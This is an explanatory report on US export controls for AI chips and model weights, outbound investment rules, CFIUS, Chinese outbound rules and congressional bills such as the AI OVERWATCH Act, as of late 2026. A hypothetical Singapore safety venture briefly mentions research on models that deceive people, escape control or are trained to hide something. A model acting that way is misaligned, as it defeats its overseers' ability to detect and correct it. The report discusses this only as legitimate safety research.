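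Congress intended these controls mainly to keep other countries from gaining military strength that would harm American security and to preserve America's lead in science and technology. The second aim can support almost any policy on AI. The Biden administration cited it in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for advanced chips worldwide. A year later, the Trump administration cited it in the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which made some of those chips easier to sell to China.

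### What counts as an export, and who decides

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines exporting as sending an item out of the United States in any manner, including by email. The definition also covers releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, so a company can export technology without sending anything abroad. Lawyers call such a release a "deemed export" and treat it as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

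Suppose a chip company in California employs an engineer who is a Chinese citizen on a work visa. To show the engineer a controlled chip design, the company needs the same permission it would need to send the design to China. This rule, on deemed exports, doesn't cover object code, the machine-readable form of a program, so the company could give the engineer a finished program to run.

BIS decides on licence applications together with other agencies, chiefly the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. Congress does not vote on them, although some members have proposed bills that would give it a larger role. An applicant's chances depend heavily on the review policy that BIS has set for the item and the destination. Under a presumption of approval, officials grant the licence unless they find a reason to refuse. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse by default, which in practice comes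 close to a ban. Case-by-case review lies between the two. BIS can therefore open or close a market by changing the review policy, without changing the list of items that need a licence.

It can also do so quickly, because ECRA exempts BIS from the usual duty to publish a draft rule and invite comments first. The January 2026 rule took effect on the day BIS published it. ECRA also rules out most court challenges under the general law on administrative decisions.

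The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not always control the content of export rules. In November 2026 it announced a major rule on remote access to chips in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). (An executive order has replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in such documents.) According to the press release, the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A foreign government negotiating over chips might therefore have to persuade several parts of the executive, and the one that signs the licences may not be the most important.

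### Selling chips to China

Before January 2026, an application to sell a chip like Nvidia's H200 to a customer in China faced a presumption of denial. BIS moved such applications to case-by-case review if the chip stays below two limits:

- a total processing performance (TPP) of less than 21,000
- a total memory bandwidth of less than 6,500 gigabytes per second

TPP measures how fast a chip calculates, adjusted for the precision of the numbers it works with. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800. The strictest category of chip controls begins at 4,800, so the new limit allowed exports of chips with several times that TPP. Nvidia's newer and faster chips remain above the new limit.

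The seller also has to meet conditions, most of which protect American customers:

- The chip was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out.
- Exports will not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from chips for American users.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States.
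- The buyer will screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use.
- An independent American laboratory has tested the chips in the United States.

If a company had shipped 600,000 units of a chip to American customers, it could ship at most 300,000 to China and Macau. That limit rises only as Americans buy more of the same chip, so it would stop rising once they switched to a newer one. The licence applicant must also name any remote users who are in China, Russia or six other places, or who have a parent company there.

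A seller that meets every condition gets only a case-by-case review, and BIS can still refuse. The relaxation covers only exports from the United States, so the presumption of denial still applies if a company ships the same chip to China from another country. Since most advanced chips are made in Taiwan, sellers who want the case-by-case review have to bring them to the United States before sending them to China.

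A Chinese company can get a case-by-case review for chips in Shanghai, but it faces a presumption of denial if it wants them for its own data centre in Malaysia. This seems odd, because the United States cannot inspect chips inside China. The difference makes more sense if the aim was to control how many chips Chinese companies get in total, because the volume cap counts only shipments to China and Macau, so chips sent to Malaysia would not count towards it.

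### Renting computing power to a Chinese company abroad

For years, Chinese companies could rent access abroad to AI chips they were not allowed to buy. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert by the law firm Wiley, traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations. The customer received the results of a calculation, but no chip, code or technical information. BIS reaffirmed the opinion in 2014.

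Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips are going. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which had moved this requirement to another part of the regulations. Some exporters may have concluded that the requirement had lapsed as well. On 31 May 2026, BIS said that it still applied, according to Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits*. So in the summer of 2026, a Chinese company needed an American licence to own a cluster of chips in Singapore, but could rent the same cluster from a Singaporean owner without one.

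The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed most of this gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November. Anyone who exports advanced chips, or transfers them abroad, now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to supply a significant volume of computing power to companies based in China or in another country under an American arms embargo. The rule attaches the licence to the chips and does not redefine renting as an export. BIS reviews applications case by case.

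Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12,000,000, or about 760 H200s. That is enough to serve a model to many customers or train a modest one, but far less than a leading company uses for a new model. BIS combines the computing power of data centres that share work over a network, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a Chinese customer's work across several sites.

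The rule still applies after the chips are sold. Suppose a Malaysian company buys 2,000 H200s to serve local banks and later rents half of them to a Chinese AI developer. It needs an American licence at that point, even if it bought the chips second-hand and never dealt with an American seller. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS left out commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because it did not think they posed the same threat.

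BIS also imposed a licence requirement on advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is, because it saw a high risk of diversion there. American companies operating in those countries are exempt if the exporter files reports. For other countries that tolerate evasion, BIS listed possible penalties such as import restrictions and a lower standing in the export control system.

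American law therefore limits what third countries can share, as well as what Americans can. Under the 1954 atomic law, other governments accepted a similar limit in return for the information they received. Malaysia has signed no such agreement, but its companies must follow the American rule to keep buying American chips. This works only as long as those chips are clearly better than the alternatives.

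### Handing over unpublished model weights

For a time, it looked as if a leading company would always need permission to give its model weights to the British government for safety testing, or to an international laboratory. In the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, BIS created the first export control on model weights, listed as 4E091. It covered closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they were trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations. BIS reasoned that thieves who obtained the weights could copy them and send them anywhere in the world instantly.

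Exporting such weights to any country would have required a licence. Officials would have presumed approval for a list of close allies and denial everywhere else, according to the National Law Review. The list included 18 foreign places, among them Britain, France, Japan and Taiwan. Companies based there could have received weights without a licence if they stored them securely.

An international body would have faced more obstacles. Austria and Switzerland were not among the 18, although the International Atomic Energy Agency has its headquarters in Vienna and many United Nations bodies have theirs in Geneva. As written, the rule would have subjected an AI agency in either city to a presumption of denial. Employing foreign staff would also have been difficult, because BIS classed weights as technology, and releasing controlled technology to a foreign employee can count as an export to that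 employee's country. BIS exempted permanent employees of companies based in the listed countries, but an international agency would not have been such a company.

BIS also claimed control over some weights that foreign companies trained abroad. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), such weights were subject to American rules if the data centre used controlled chips. A French developer that trained a large enough closed model in France on Nvidia chips would have had to check American law before sending the weights to Brazil.

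None of this had practical force. Companies did not have to comply until 15 May 2025, and that month Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement staff not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, as Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports. The control on weights stayed in the regulations until BIS removed it, along with most of the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule, in the November 2026 rule.

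As of December 2026, the control list has no entry for model weights. Unpublished weights probably still fall under the export regulations, in the residual category for items the list does not name. Companies can send such items to most countries without a licence, but they need one for embargoed countries, for recipients on government blacklists, and for certain uses, such as work on weapons of mass destruction. A model built specially for military use could also fall under the State Department's separate rules on arms exports. On this reading, an American company could send an ordinary commercial model's weights to the British government without a licence from BIS.

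A cautious company would probably ask anyway, because in June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official who blamed the company's response to concerns about vulnerabilities in Fable 5 and said it had damaged the government's trust. About two weeks later, the department was preparing to lift the controls, and the company was expected to reactivate the models for their users once it had permission (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*).

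Commerce had at least two ways to restrict exports of these models. The entry for model weights was still in the regulations at the time, although BIS was not enforcing it. BIS could also notify an individual company that a particular export needed a licence because of who might use it or how. The weights entry is now gone, but BIS can still issue such notices, so a company cannot infer from the entry's absence that it will be free to share its next model.

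The episode also affected people who only used the models and never received their weights. This had looked like the safest form of sharing, because BIS has long held that an American company does not export software by letting foreigners use it on an American server, provided they cannot download it or receive its code. The AI Diffusion Rule placed no new restrictions on such access. A government that has been promised access to an American model should probably not assume that this access is safe from export controls.

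### Publishing weights openly

A company that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download needs no export licence. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software falls outside the export regulations once it is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Posting it on a public website is enough. A model that users can download only after promising not to redistribute it might not qualify.

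This means that a company that cannot get a licence to transfer a model's weights to one country can lawfully publish them to everyone, including China. Few companies would want to, because they would be giving away the product they sell. The 1946 Act had a similar quirk, but under it the Atomic Energy Commission, rather than a company, decided what to release.

Even the AI Diffusion Rule did not restrict the export of published model weights. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that the rule also exempted any closed model trained with less computing power than the most advanced published one. If a Chinese company had published the weights of a very large model, American companies could have exported their own smaller closed models without a licence. This was sensible, since there is little point in restricting a model when better ones are free, but it meant that a rival could loosen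 the American control without the US government's agreement.

BIS could narrow the exemption for published material, as it has done before. Some encryption software remains controlled even after publication, as do computer files that a machine tool can use directly to make the frame of a gun. BIS added the exception for gun files in 2020. It could add a similar one for powerful model weights simply by issuing a new rule.

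Such a rule would raise free speech questions under the First Amendment. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, and argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections in case they do. The gun exception is only a partial precedent, because it covers files that are ready to make a physical object. Courts might likewise treat weights as a working tool, or they might treat publishing them more like publishing research.

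Enforcement would also have to come before publication. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they are public. Export controls then work only at the right chokepoints. Computing power is an obvious one, since weights are of little use to someone without enough chips to run them.

### Compared with the 1946 Act

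| | Atomic Energy Act of 1946 | Export controls on AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A new discovery | Secret from the start if it fell under Restricted Data | The discoverer can normally publish it |
| Equipment or materials | Ore by licence, no export of fissionable material | Licence for advanced chips going to China and some other countries |
| The finished capability | No authority to export a bomb | No general control on weights, but Commerce can act against particular models |
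| Release to the whole world | The Commission decided | The owner decides |
| Who can loosen the main limits | Congress | The executive, usually by a new rule |

The main barrier to sharing knowledge about AI is usually commercial secrecy. A researcher who finds a much better way to train a model can post it online immediately if their employer agrees. The government has no equivalent of Restricted Data for AI, although a model that could reproduce nuclear weapon designs might contain some Restricted Data, and the existing law on such data would then apply to it.

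The difference between licensing and a ban is smaller for chips, because Chinese customers need a licence to get the most advanced ones and officials presume they will refuse it. The biggest change is in who can lift the restrictions. Truman would have needed the approval of both houses of Congress to give Britain plant designs, but in January 2026 BIS opened the way to H200 sales with a six-page notice.

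A president who wants to offer China chips as part of a deal on AI has a large advantage in not needing to amend a statute first. But China will see that a later notice could close the market again just as quickly. The president also has less to offer than the wide legal power suggests, because a licence allows Nvidia to sell chips but doesn't oblige Nvidia to sell them or a Chinese company to buy them.

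### Do the controls slow China down?

Supporters think the chip controls keep Chinese developers short of computing power while AI is advancing fastest. Critics, most prominently Nvidia, think the controls give the Chinese market to Chinese chipmakers, who use the money and experience to catch up.

Chinese developers have provided some of the best evidence for the supporters. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money. In the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS cited reports that other Chinese firms had used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips, and the November 2026 rule exists because so many were renting them abroad. Companies would hardly have gone to this trouble if they could have bought equally good chips at home. Domestic supply was also limited. Kessler told Congress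 in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, could make no more than 200,000 that year.

The same evidence shows that the controls had gaps. A company that rents a large cluster in Malaysia loses some time and money but can still train a model. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on about 2,000 H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the first American limits. Critics of the controls took this as proof that scarcity had made Chinese engineers more efficient, while supporters took it as proof that the early limits were too loose. Both readings are plausible, and the case gives little reason to prefer either.

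The critics' evidence comes mostly from the chip industry. In August 2023, less than a year after the first broad controls, Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made in China, sooner than many American officials had expected. In May 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure and said that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. Huang had an interest in selling more chips, just as Kessler had in defending the controls. Still, a fall of that size means that many Chinese customers had switched from American chips to Chinese suppliers.

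China wanted its own chip industry before the controls of October 2022. Its government had set up a national semiconductor fund in 2014, much as Attlee's ministers authorised a plutonium reactor before Congress cut Britain off from American nuclear information. But British ministers were the only customers for a British bomb, whereas Chinese chipmakers had to win over private companies that preferred Nvidia. The controls turned those companies into customers for Chinese chips. They therefore probably affected China's chip industry more than the Atomic Energy Act affected Britain's determination to have a bomb.

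Both sides could be right, because they are mostly talking about different industries. The controls have probably slowed Chinese AI developers, who would have trained larger models with more chips, and have probably helped Chinese chipmakers find customers. The effect on developers came quickly, while the effect on chipmakers builds up over years. Someone who expects the next two or three years of AI to be decisive therefore has good reason to favour the controls, and someone who expects a contest lasting decades has more reason to worry about them.

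The critics' case against export controls is much weaker for chipmaking machines, which the United States has also controlled since 2022. An H200 sold in China takes a sale away from Huawei, but an advanced chipmaking machine would help Huawei's suppliers produce more. A government that fully accepted the critics' argument could still sell chips and withhold the machines, and the January 2026 rule was a step in that direction.

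That policy may have come too late to keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for them. Chinese developers still want the better American chips, so their government is accepting slower AI development in exchange for a supply that Washington can't cut off. De Gaulle turned down Kennedy's missiles for a similar reason, after France had built enough of its own industry to do without them.

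## Limits on joint ventures: outbound investment rules and CFIUS

Export licences do not cover joint ownership of a company with a foreign partner. If an American firm invests $20 million in a Chinese AI developer but sends it no controlled items, BIS has nothing to license, yet the developer still gains. US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), a proposed rule, refers to the "intangible benefits" that often accompany American investment, such as management advice and introductions to customers and skilled staff.

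The Treasury's outbound investment programme restricts American investment and partnerships in China. CFIUS, which the Treasury Secretary chairs, reviews foreign investment in American businesses. A joint venture might have to satisfy both and also get export licences.

### The outbound programme

The US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule* (2024) took effect on 2 January 2025. It applies to American citizens and permanent residents anywhere, organisations set up under American law, and anyone in the United States. A non-profit research institute has the same duties as a venture capital fund. China, including Hong Kong and Macau, is the only target so far.

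For AI, the rule bans a deal if the Chinese company or the joint venture develops a system that

- is only for military, government intelligence or mass surveillance use, or that the developer intends for such use
- took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computational operations to train
- took more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, mainly on biological sequence data.

Below these limits, the American party must notify the Treasury within 30 days of completing the deal if training the system took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations. It must also give notice for smaller systems if the developer intends them for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing (trying to break into a computer system to find its weaknesses) or controlling robots.

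By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes six operations per parameter for each token (piece of text) it learns from. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, so the American party must report the deal. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on the same text needs 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which makes the deal illegal. The ban starts at a tenth of the computing power that the AI Diffusion Rule set for its control on model weights.

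The Treasury wrote the rule to cover joint ventures "wherever located". The American party to a joint venture has to ask what the new venture plans to do, rather than whether the Chinese company already does restricted work, as in most deals. A Chinese university that has never trained a model therefore comes under the rule if it joins a venture that will train one. The law firm Covington (2024) concluded that the rule effectively regulates what companies can do in China, as well as what they can invest in.

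The rule does not define "joint venture". The US-China Business Council (2024), which represents American companies, had asked the Treasury to limit the term to a jointly owned legal entity. Because the rule has no such limit, it is unclear whether two laboratories form a joint venture by signing a long-term research agreement without creating a company.

Companies have to answer such questions themselves. The rule gave them no way to submit a deal for clearance or get an advisory opinion (Nixon Peabody, 2024). The Treasury received only about 100 notifications in the first 21 months. In October 2026 it imposed its first penalty, a $200,000 fine on Amidi, the parent of the start-up investor Plug and Play. Amidi had not reported that a Chinese fund it controlled put about $92,000 into a robotics company, according to *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program,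 Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026). So a small research venture can't assume that the Treasury will overlook it.

### From an emergency order to a statute

President Biden based the programme on a national emergency he declared in August 2023, and a later president could have ended it without Congress. Congress changed this in the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act, which Trump signed on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence act. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb notes that revoking the programme would now effectively require congressional approval. But the statute lapses after seven years unless Congress renews it, according to *COINS Act* (2026).

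The Act has no effect until the Treasury issues new regulations, which it must do by 13 March 2027, according to Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026). The Treasury published its proposal on 22 October 2026 and is taking comments until 7 December. The 2024 rule stays in force in the meantime, and the new one will not apply to earlier deals, according to the law firm Wiley's *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026). The proposal adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia to the countries covered.

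The largest change for AI is that the proposed rule would ban Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop any AI system, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026). Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) says the Treasury dropped the computing thresholds because AI is advancing too fast for one number to identify the advanced models. It interprets the new definition as covering anything that runs on a model, including agent software and humanoid robots. Investments under $50,000 would be exempt, as would many purely financial investments, such as buying stocks, according to Wiseman and Tang's *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026). Neither exemption would help a sizeable research venture.

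The Treasury, more than Congress, seems to have chosen the flat ban. Skadden describes the Act as largely adopting the existing prohibitions and notification requirements. If that is right, the Treasury could keep the thresholds in its final rule, or write an exception for safety research, without new legislation.

### What CFIUS can review

CFIUS is an interagency committee created in 1975, and Congress greatly expanded its powers in 2018. It can review any deal that could give a foreign person control of an American business. A foreign person can have control with much less than a majority of the shares, since a veto over important decisions may be enough.

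CFIUS can also review some minority investments if the American business works with critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The investment must give the foreign investor a board or observer seat, access to non-public technical information, or a role in important decisions. "Critical technologies" mostly means items on the export control lists. Model weights are no longer on those lists, so CFIUS may now find it harder to review minority investments in a company that only develops models, though it could still review a foreign takeover.

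CFIUS can review a joint venture if one party contributes an American business and a foreign person could control that business through the venture. A working research team in California, with its contracts, software and equipment, probably counts as an American business, but money alone, a piece of land or a few machines do not.

CFIUS can clear a deal, negotiate or impose conditions, or refer it to the president, who can prohibit it or order the foreign owner to sell. Typical conditions limit who can see sensitive data or require that American citizens hold certain jobs. The parties to some deals must file in advance, including when a foreign government's company takes a quarter or more of a business in one of the three sensitive groups. CFIUS can also review a completed deal that nobody submitted to it, with no time limit.

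Chinese owners of data businesses have fared badly:

- In 2019 CFIUS made Kunlun, a Chinese gaming company, agree to sell the dating app Grindr, more than three years after Kunlun had bought its first stake.
- The same year it forced iCarbonX, a Chinese company that applies AI to health data, to give up its majority stake in PatientsLikeMe, an online network for patients.
- In 2020 Trump ordered a Chinese company to sell StayNTouch, which makes hotel software, and ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business.

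The TikTok dispute ended in January 2026, after Congress had passed a separate law, with a joint venture that American-led owners control and in which ByteDance kept just under 20%. So the American government will accept a Chinese minority partner in a sensitive business if the president wants the deal, but this deal kept a popular app running and took control away from the Chinese side.

There is less evidence on AI developers, partly because few Chinese investors now try to buy into them. Many others withdraw when CFIUS objects, so formal refusals understate its influence. The closest AI case came in March 2025, when CFIUS cleared the sale of shares in the American chipmaker Cerebras to G42, an Abu Dhabi company with past links to China, after G42 agreed to take non-voting shares. The US Treasury's *Request for Information Pertaining to the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (February 2026)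 sought comments on a scheme to streamline reviews for investors the Treasury knows well, which a Chinese state laboratory would be unlikely to join.

### China's own rules

A joint venture also needs permission from Beijing. China's State Council announced a regulation on outbound investment on 1 June 2026, which took effect a month later. CNA's *China imposes 'national security' rules on overseas investments* (2026) describes it as a sweeping legal framework for influencing flows of capital and people across the border. On 1 December, more detailed measures from the state planning agency replaced rules from 2017, according to Global Times' *China’s revised administrative measures for outbound investment take effect* (2026).

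The Chinese rules go further than the American ones in one respect. They cover sending technical experts abroad and running training programmes there, and they may require extra approvals for joint ventures and cross-border research, according to China Money Network's *China Strengthens Oversight on Overseas Investments in Key Tech Sectors* (2026). The American outbound programme, by contrast, has no rule against taking a job. *China's New Outbound Investment Rule Reshapes Deal Risk*, a Law360 article by lawyers at Freshfields, reports that the Chinese penalties include personal liability.

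Both governments have already scrutinized American deals with Manus, an AI start-up from China that moved its legal home to Singapore. In 2025 the Treasury examined an investment in Manus by Benchmark, an American venture capital firm, but struggled to justify the review because of the move, according to Rhodium Group. *Beijing clarifies outbound investment rules after Manus deal block* (Cheng, 2026) reports that China then barred Meta from buying Manus. The Treasury's proposal would make such a move less useful because it takes into account where a company does its main business and who can direct its management.

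### A safety research company in Singapore

Suppose an American AI company and a laboratory owned by the Chinese government want to found a safety research company in Singapore. Each would put in $10 million and own half, and neither could make decisions for the joint venture without the other's consent. The joint venture would study how advanced models deceive people or escape control, and would publish its results.

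The outbound programme covers the venture if it does restricted work. The laboratory counts as Chinese because it is part of the Chinese government, regardless of the Singapore address. The rule has no exception for research that aims to make AI safer, so coverage depends on what the researchers build.

| The venture's work | Rule in force | October 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Testing published models without changing them | Probably outside the programme | Unclear, since testing software that runs on a model may count as an AI system |
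| Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens | Notify | Banned |
| Building a small AI system to find security flaws | Notify | Banned |
| Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens | Banned | Banned |
| Retraining a published model of that size for internal experiments | Probably allowed | Banned, unless the Treasury keeps the exception for internal use |

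The last row matters most, because much safety research involves taking a capable model, training it further so that it hides something, and testing whether the researchers' methods can detect this. Under the present rule, substantially modifying a model counts as developing it. The rule makes an exception for fine-tuning (further training) strictly for the venture's own internal, non-commercial use. But the researchers would probably lose the exception if they produced a safer version of the model and licensed it to others, or perhaps even if they gave it back to the two parents. The exception also doesn't apply if they use the model for penetration testing, which a safety laboratory would want to study.

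Changing the ownership shares does not help much, because the venture would still be a joint venture with a Chinese partner. If each partner owned exactly half, the venture would count as a Chinese person, so later American investment in it could be a new restricted deal. If the American company took 51%, the venture would become its "controlled foreign entity", and the company would have to take all reasonable steps to keep it out of banned deals. Any Americans on the venture's board would also have to stay out of decisions on deals that the rule bans for Americans.

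CFIUS would probably have no power over the venture if the American company contributed only cash and the new company had no American operations. It would have power if the American company moved its existing San Francisco safety team into the venture, because the laboratory's veto could then amount to control of an American business. CFIUS can still act against a venture based abroad. In 2020 it made Ekso Bionics, a Californian maker of robotic exoskeletons, leave a joint venture in China after finding that no conditions could remove the security risk.

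The venture would need export licences for any advanced chips it used in Singapore. If the laboratory were on one of BIS's blacklists, the American company might need a licence even to send it ordinary unpublished technical information. The laboratory would also need Beijing's approval to put money into the venture, and probably to send scientists.

As of early December 2026, the venture could therefore lawfully test published models and retrain them internally, if it avoided penetration testing and got its licences and Chinese approval. It could also train modest models of its own if the American company notified the Treasury. It would need an exemption to study the largest models by building them. An American company can ask the Treasury to exempt a deal on national-interest grounds, according to the National Law Review, and Skadden reports that the COINS Act keeps the Treasury's power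 to grant such exemptions. If the Treasury adopts its proposal unchanged, the venture would need an exemption for nearly everything except perhaps testing.

The partners could also give up joint ownership. Two separate laboratories could agree on a list of experiments, run them independently and publish the results. This would avoid most of the rules if nobody called the agreement a joint venture. However, each side would learn little beyond what the other chose to publish.

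### Would a treaty body or a government project escape?

The present rule does not apply to the official business of the United States government, including work by its employees, contractors and grantees. If a federal agency hired the American AI company to do its half of the safety research, a venture that would be illegal as a private deal could be lawful, and even the 10<sup>25</sup> limit would not apply. For this to work, the final version of the new rule would have to keep this exclusion, and China would still have to approve the venture.

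How the outbound investment programme would affect an international agency depends on how American companies take part. Governments could found the agency without making a restricted investment, since the American government's part would be official business. An American company could probably give the agency money or sell it services, because the programme covers ownership, certain loans, property and joint ventures, but not gifts. A company that became a founding member alongside a Chinese ministry would have a weaker case that the programme doesn't apply, because the rules don't define "joint venture".

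Rhodium Group describes a proposed test under which an organisation would count as Chinese if a Chinese citizen could direct its management "by contract, or otherwise". Read literally, this might include an international AI agency with a Chinese director-general, even if China had only one vote among a hundred. The Treasury presumably does not intend this, but an American company could not safely build a laboratory with the agency until the Treasury confirmed that the test did not cover it.

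The founders could resolve the doubt through the agency's treaty or its implementing statute. Congress did something similar in section 8 of the 1946 Act, which let an approved international arrangement override the atomic restrictions. An executive agreement that Congress had not approved could not override the COINS Act, so a president relying on one would have to use the exemptions in the COINS Act.

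## Congress and China: legislative limits on AI offers

In January 2026 BIS opened the Chinese market to Nvidia's H200 chips without a vote in Congress. Members of both parties have since tried to limit the president's power to allow such sales on his own, and by early December they were close to succeeding. They have done much less to stop him from talking to China. When Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to a dialogue on "super intelligence", no law required Trump to ask Congress first.

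Congress can limit an offer in several ways, which leave the president with different amounts of room.

| Instrument | Example | What a president needs in order to go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | No licences to sell China the most advanced chips | A new law, or the end of the ban's term |
| Notice and disapproval | Major arms sales | A 30-day wait, and enough votes in one house to sustain a veto |
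| Notice and certification | The Senate's first bill on chip licences | A 30-day wait, and officials willing to certify that the sale is safe |
| Spending rider (a condition on how an agency spends its money) | The Wolf Amendment on NASA and China | A certification to Congress, or another agency to do the work |

Congress can also put any of these into a bill that the president wants for other reasons, so vetoing it would mean losing the rest of the bill. It usually uses the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill.

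### Why 300 resolutions have blocked no arms sale

The best-known chip bill copies the Arms Export Control Act of 1976. Under that law, the executive must formally notify Congress before it approves a major arms sale, usually by 30 days, or by 15 days for sales to NATO members and some other allies. Congress can then block the sale by joint resolution. Members have introduced about 300 of these resolutions, and none has stopped a sale (Khawam 2026, *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*).

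This is mostly because the president can veto a joint resolution. If everyone votes, opponents of a sale need 67 senators and 290 representatives to override him, so 34 senators are enough to save the sale. The same number can defeat a treaty the president supports. Opponents of arms sales had better odds before 1983, when they could still use a concurrent resolution, which the president cannot veto.

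Ronald Reagan came closest to having Congress block an arms sale. In 1986 both houses voted against selling missiles to Saudi Arabia. Reagan vetoed the resolution but dropped the Stinger anti-aircraft missiles from the sale. The Senate upheld the veto by one vote, so the smaller sale went ahead.

Most of the bargaining happens in private, before the State Department sends Congress formal notice of a sale. The department typically tells the relevant committees about the sale 20 to 40 days before that notice, and their staff ask for classified briefings and raise objections. If a committee's chair or senior minority member places a "hold", the department generally does not send the notice until they have settled the matter. One member can therefore delay a sale, even though blocking it over a president's veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

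A hold has no legal force. In February 2025 the Trump administration ignored one and formally notified Congress of $8 billion in arms sales to Israel. Presidents usually respect holds to avoid a public quarrel that might embarrass the buyer, and because Congress might respond with a stricter law. This is anticipatory consent again, similar to when Vandenberg and his colleagues visited Truman in 1945, but the committees now have a regular procedure for it.

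Khawam doubts that holds would work as well for chips. The arms-sales system depends on both branches wanting it to work, but Congress wrote the chip bill to restrain an administration that opposed it. Without private talks beforehand, members would have 30 days to judge a complicated transaction and would then have little hope of overriding a veto.

### Two versions of the AI OVERWATCH Act

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wrote the House version. The committee approved it 42 to 2 on 21 January 2026, with one member voting "present". Its members were reacting to BIS's January rule. According to Khawam, the rule's cap on shipments still allowed China nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, about twice what Chinese factories were likely to make in 2026.

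Mast's bill divided advanced chips into two groups. For chips like the H200, the Commerce Department would have to notify two committees at least 30 days before approving a licence to export them to China or another "country of concern", and Congress could pass a joint resolution against it. FDD Action (2026), a group that lobbied for the bill, presented this as the same oversight that Congress has had over arms sales since 1976. For more powerful chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell line, Commerce would have to refuse every application. The president could not waive the ban, even in an emergency.

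In April six senators, three from each party, introduced a companion bill. Its lead sponsors were Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) kept the ban and the 30-day wait but contained no procedure for disapproval, so Congress would have had to pass an ordinary law to stop a licence.

The Senate version might have blocked more sales, although it looks weaker, because of what officials would have had to certify. They would have had to state that the government had no information indicating that the buyer had ever supported China's military, intelligence or surveillance capabilities, even indirectly. The Defense Department lists Tencent, one of the most likely buyers, as a Chinese military company, so it is hard to see how officials could have certified this about it. They would also have had to certify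 that the sale would not harm America's lead over China in total installed computing power. Almost any large sale would fail this test if it were read literally.

The bill also banned some fairly modest chips. It covered any data-centre chip with a total processing performance of 21,000 or more, the same cutoff as in BIS's January rule, but the limit fell to 4,800 for chips that first went on sale after 1 January 2026. A new chip with a third of the H200's performance therefore could not get a licence, even though the H200 itself still could. The sponsors wanted to stop Nvidia from designing chips to fall just under the limits, as it had with the earlier H20.

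Both versions would have cancelled existing licences and frozen new ones until two weeks after the administration sent Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". Both would also have let American cloud companies that met security standards move chips to data centres in most other countries without a licence, as long as the companies kept control of the chips. Congress had favoured allies in a similar way when it loosened the atomic rules in the 1950s.

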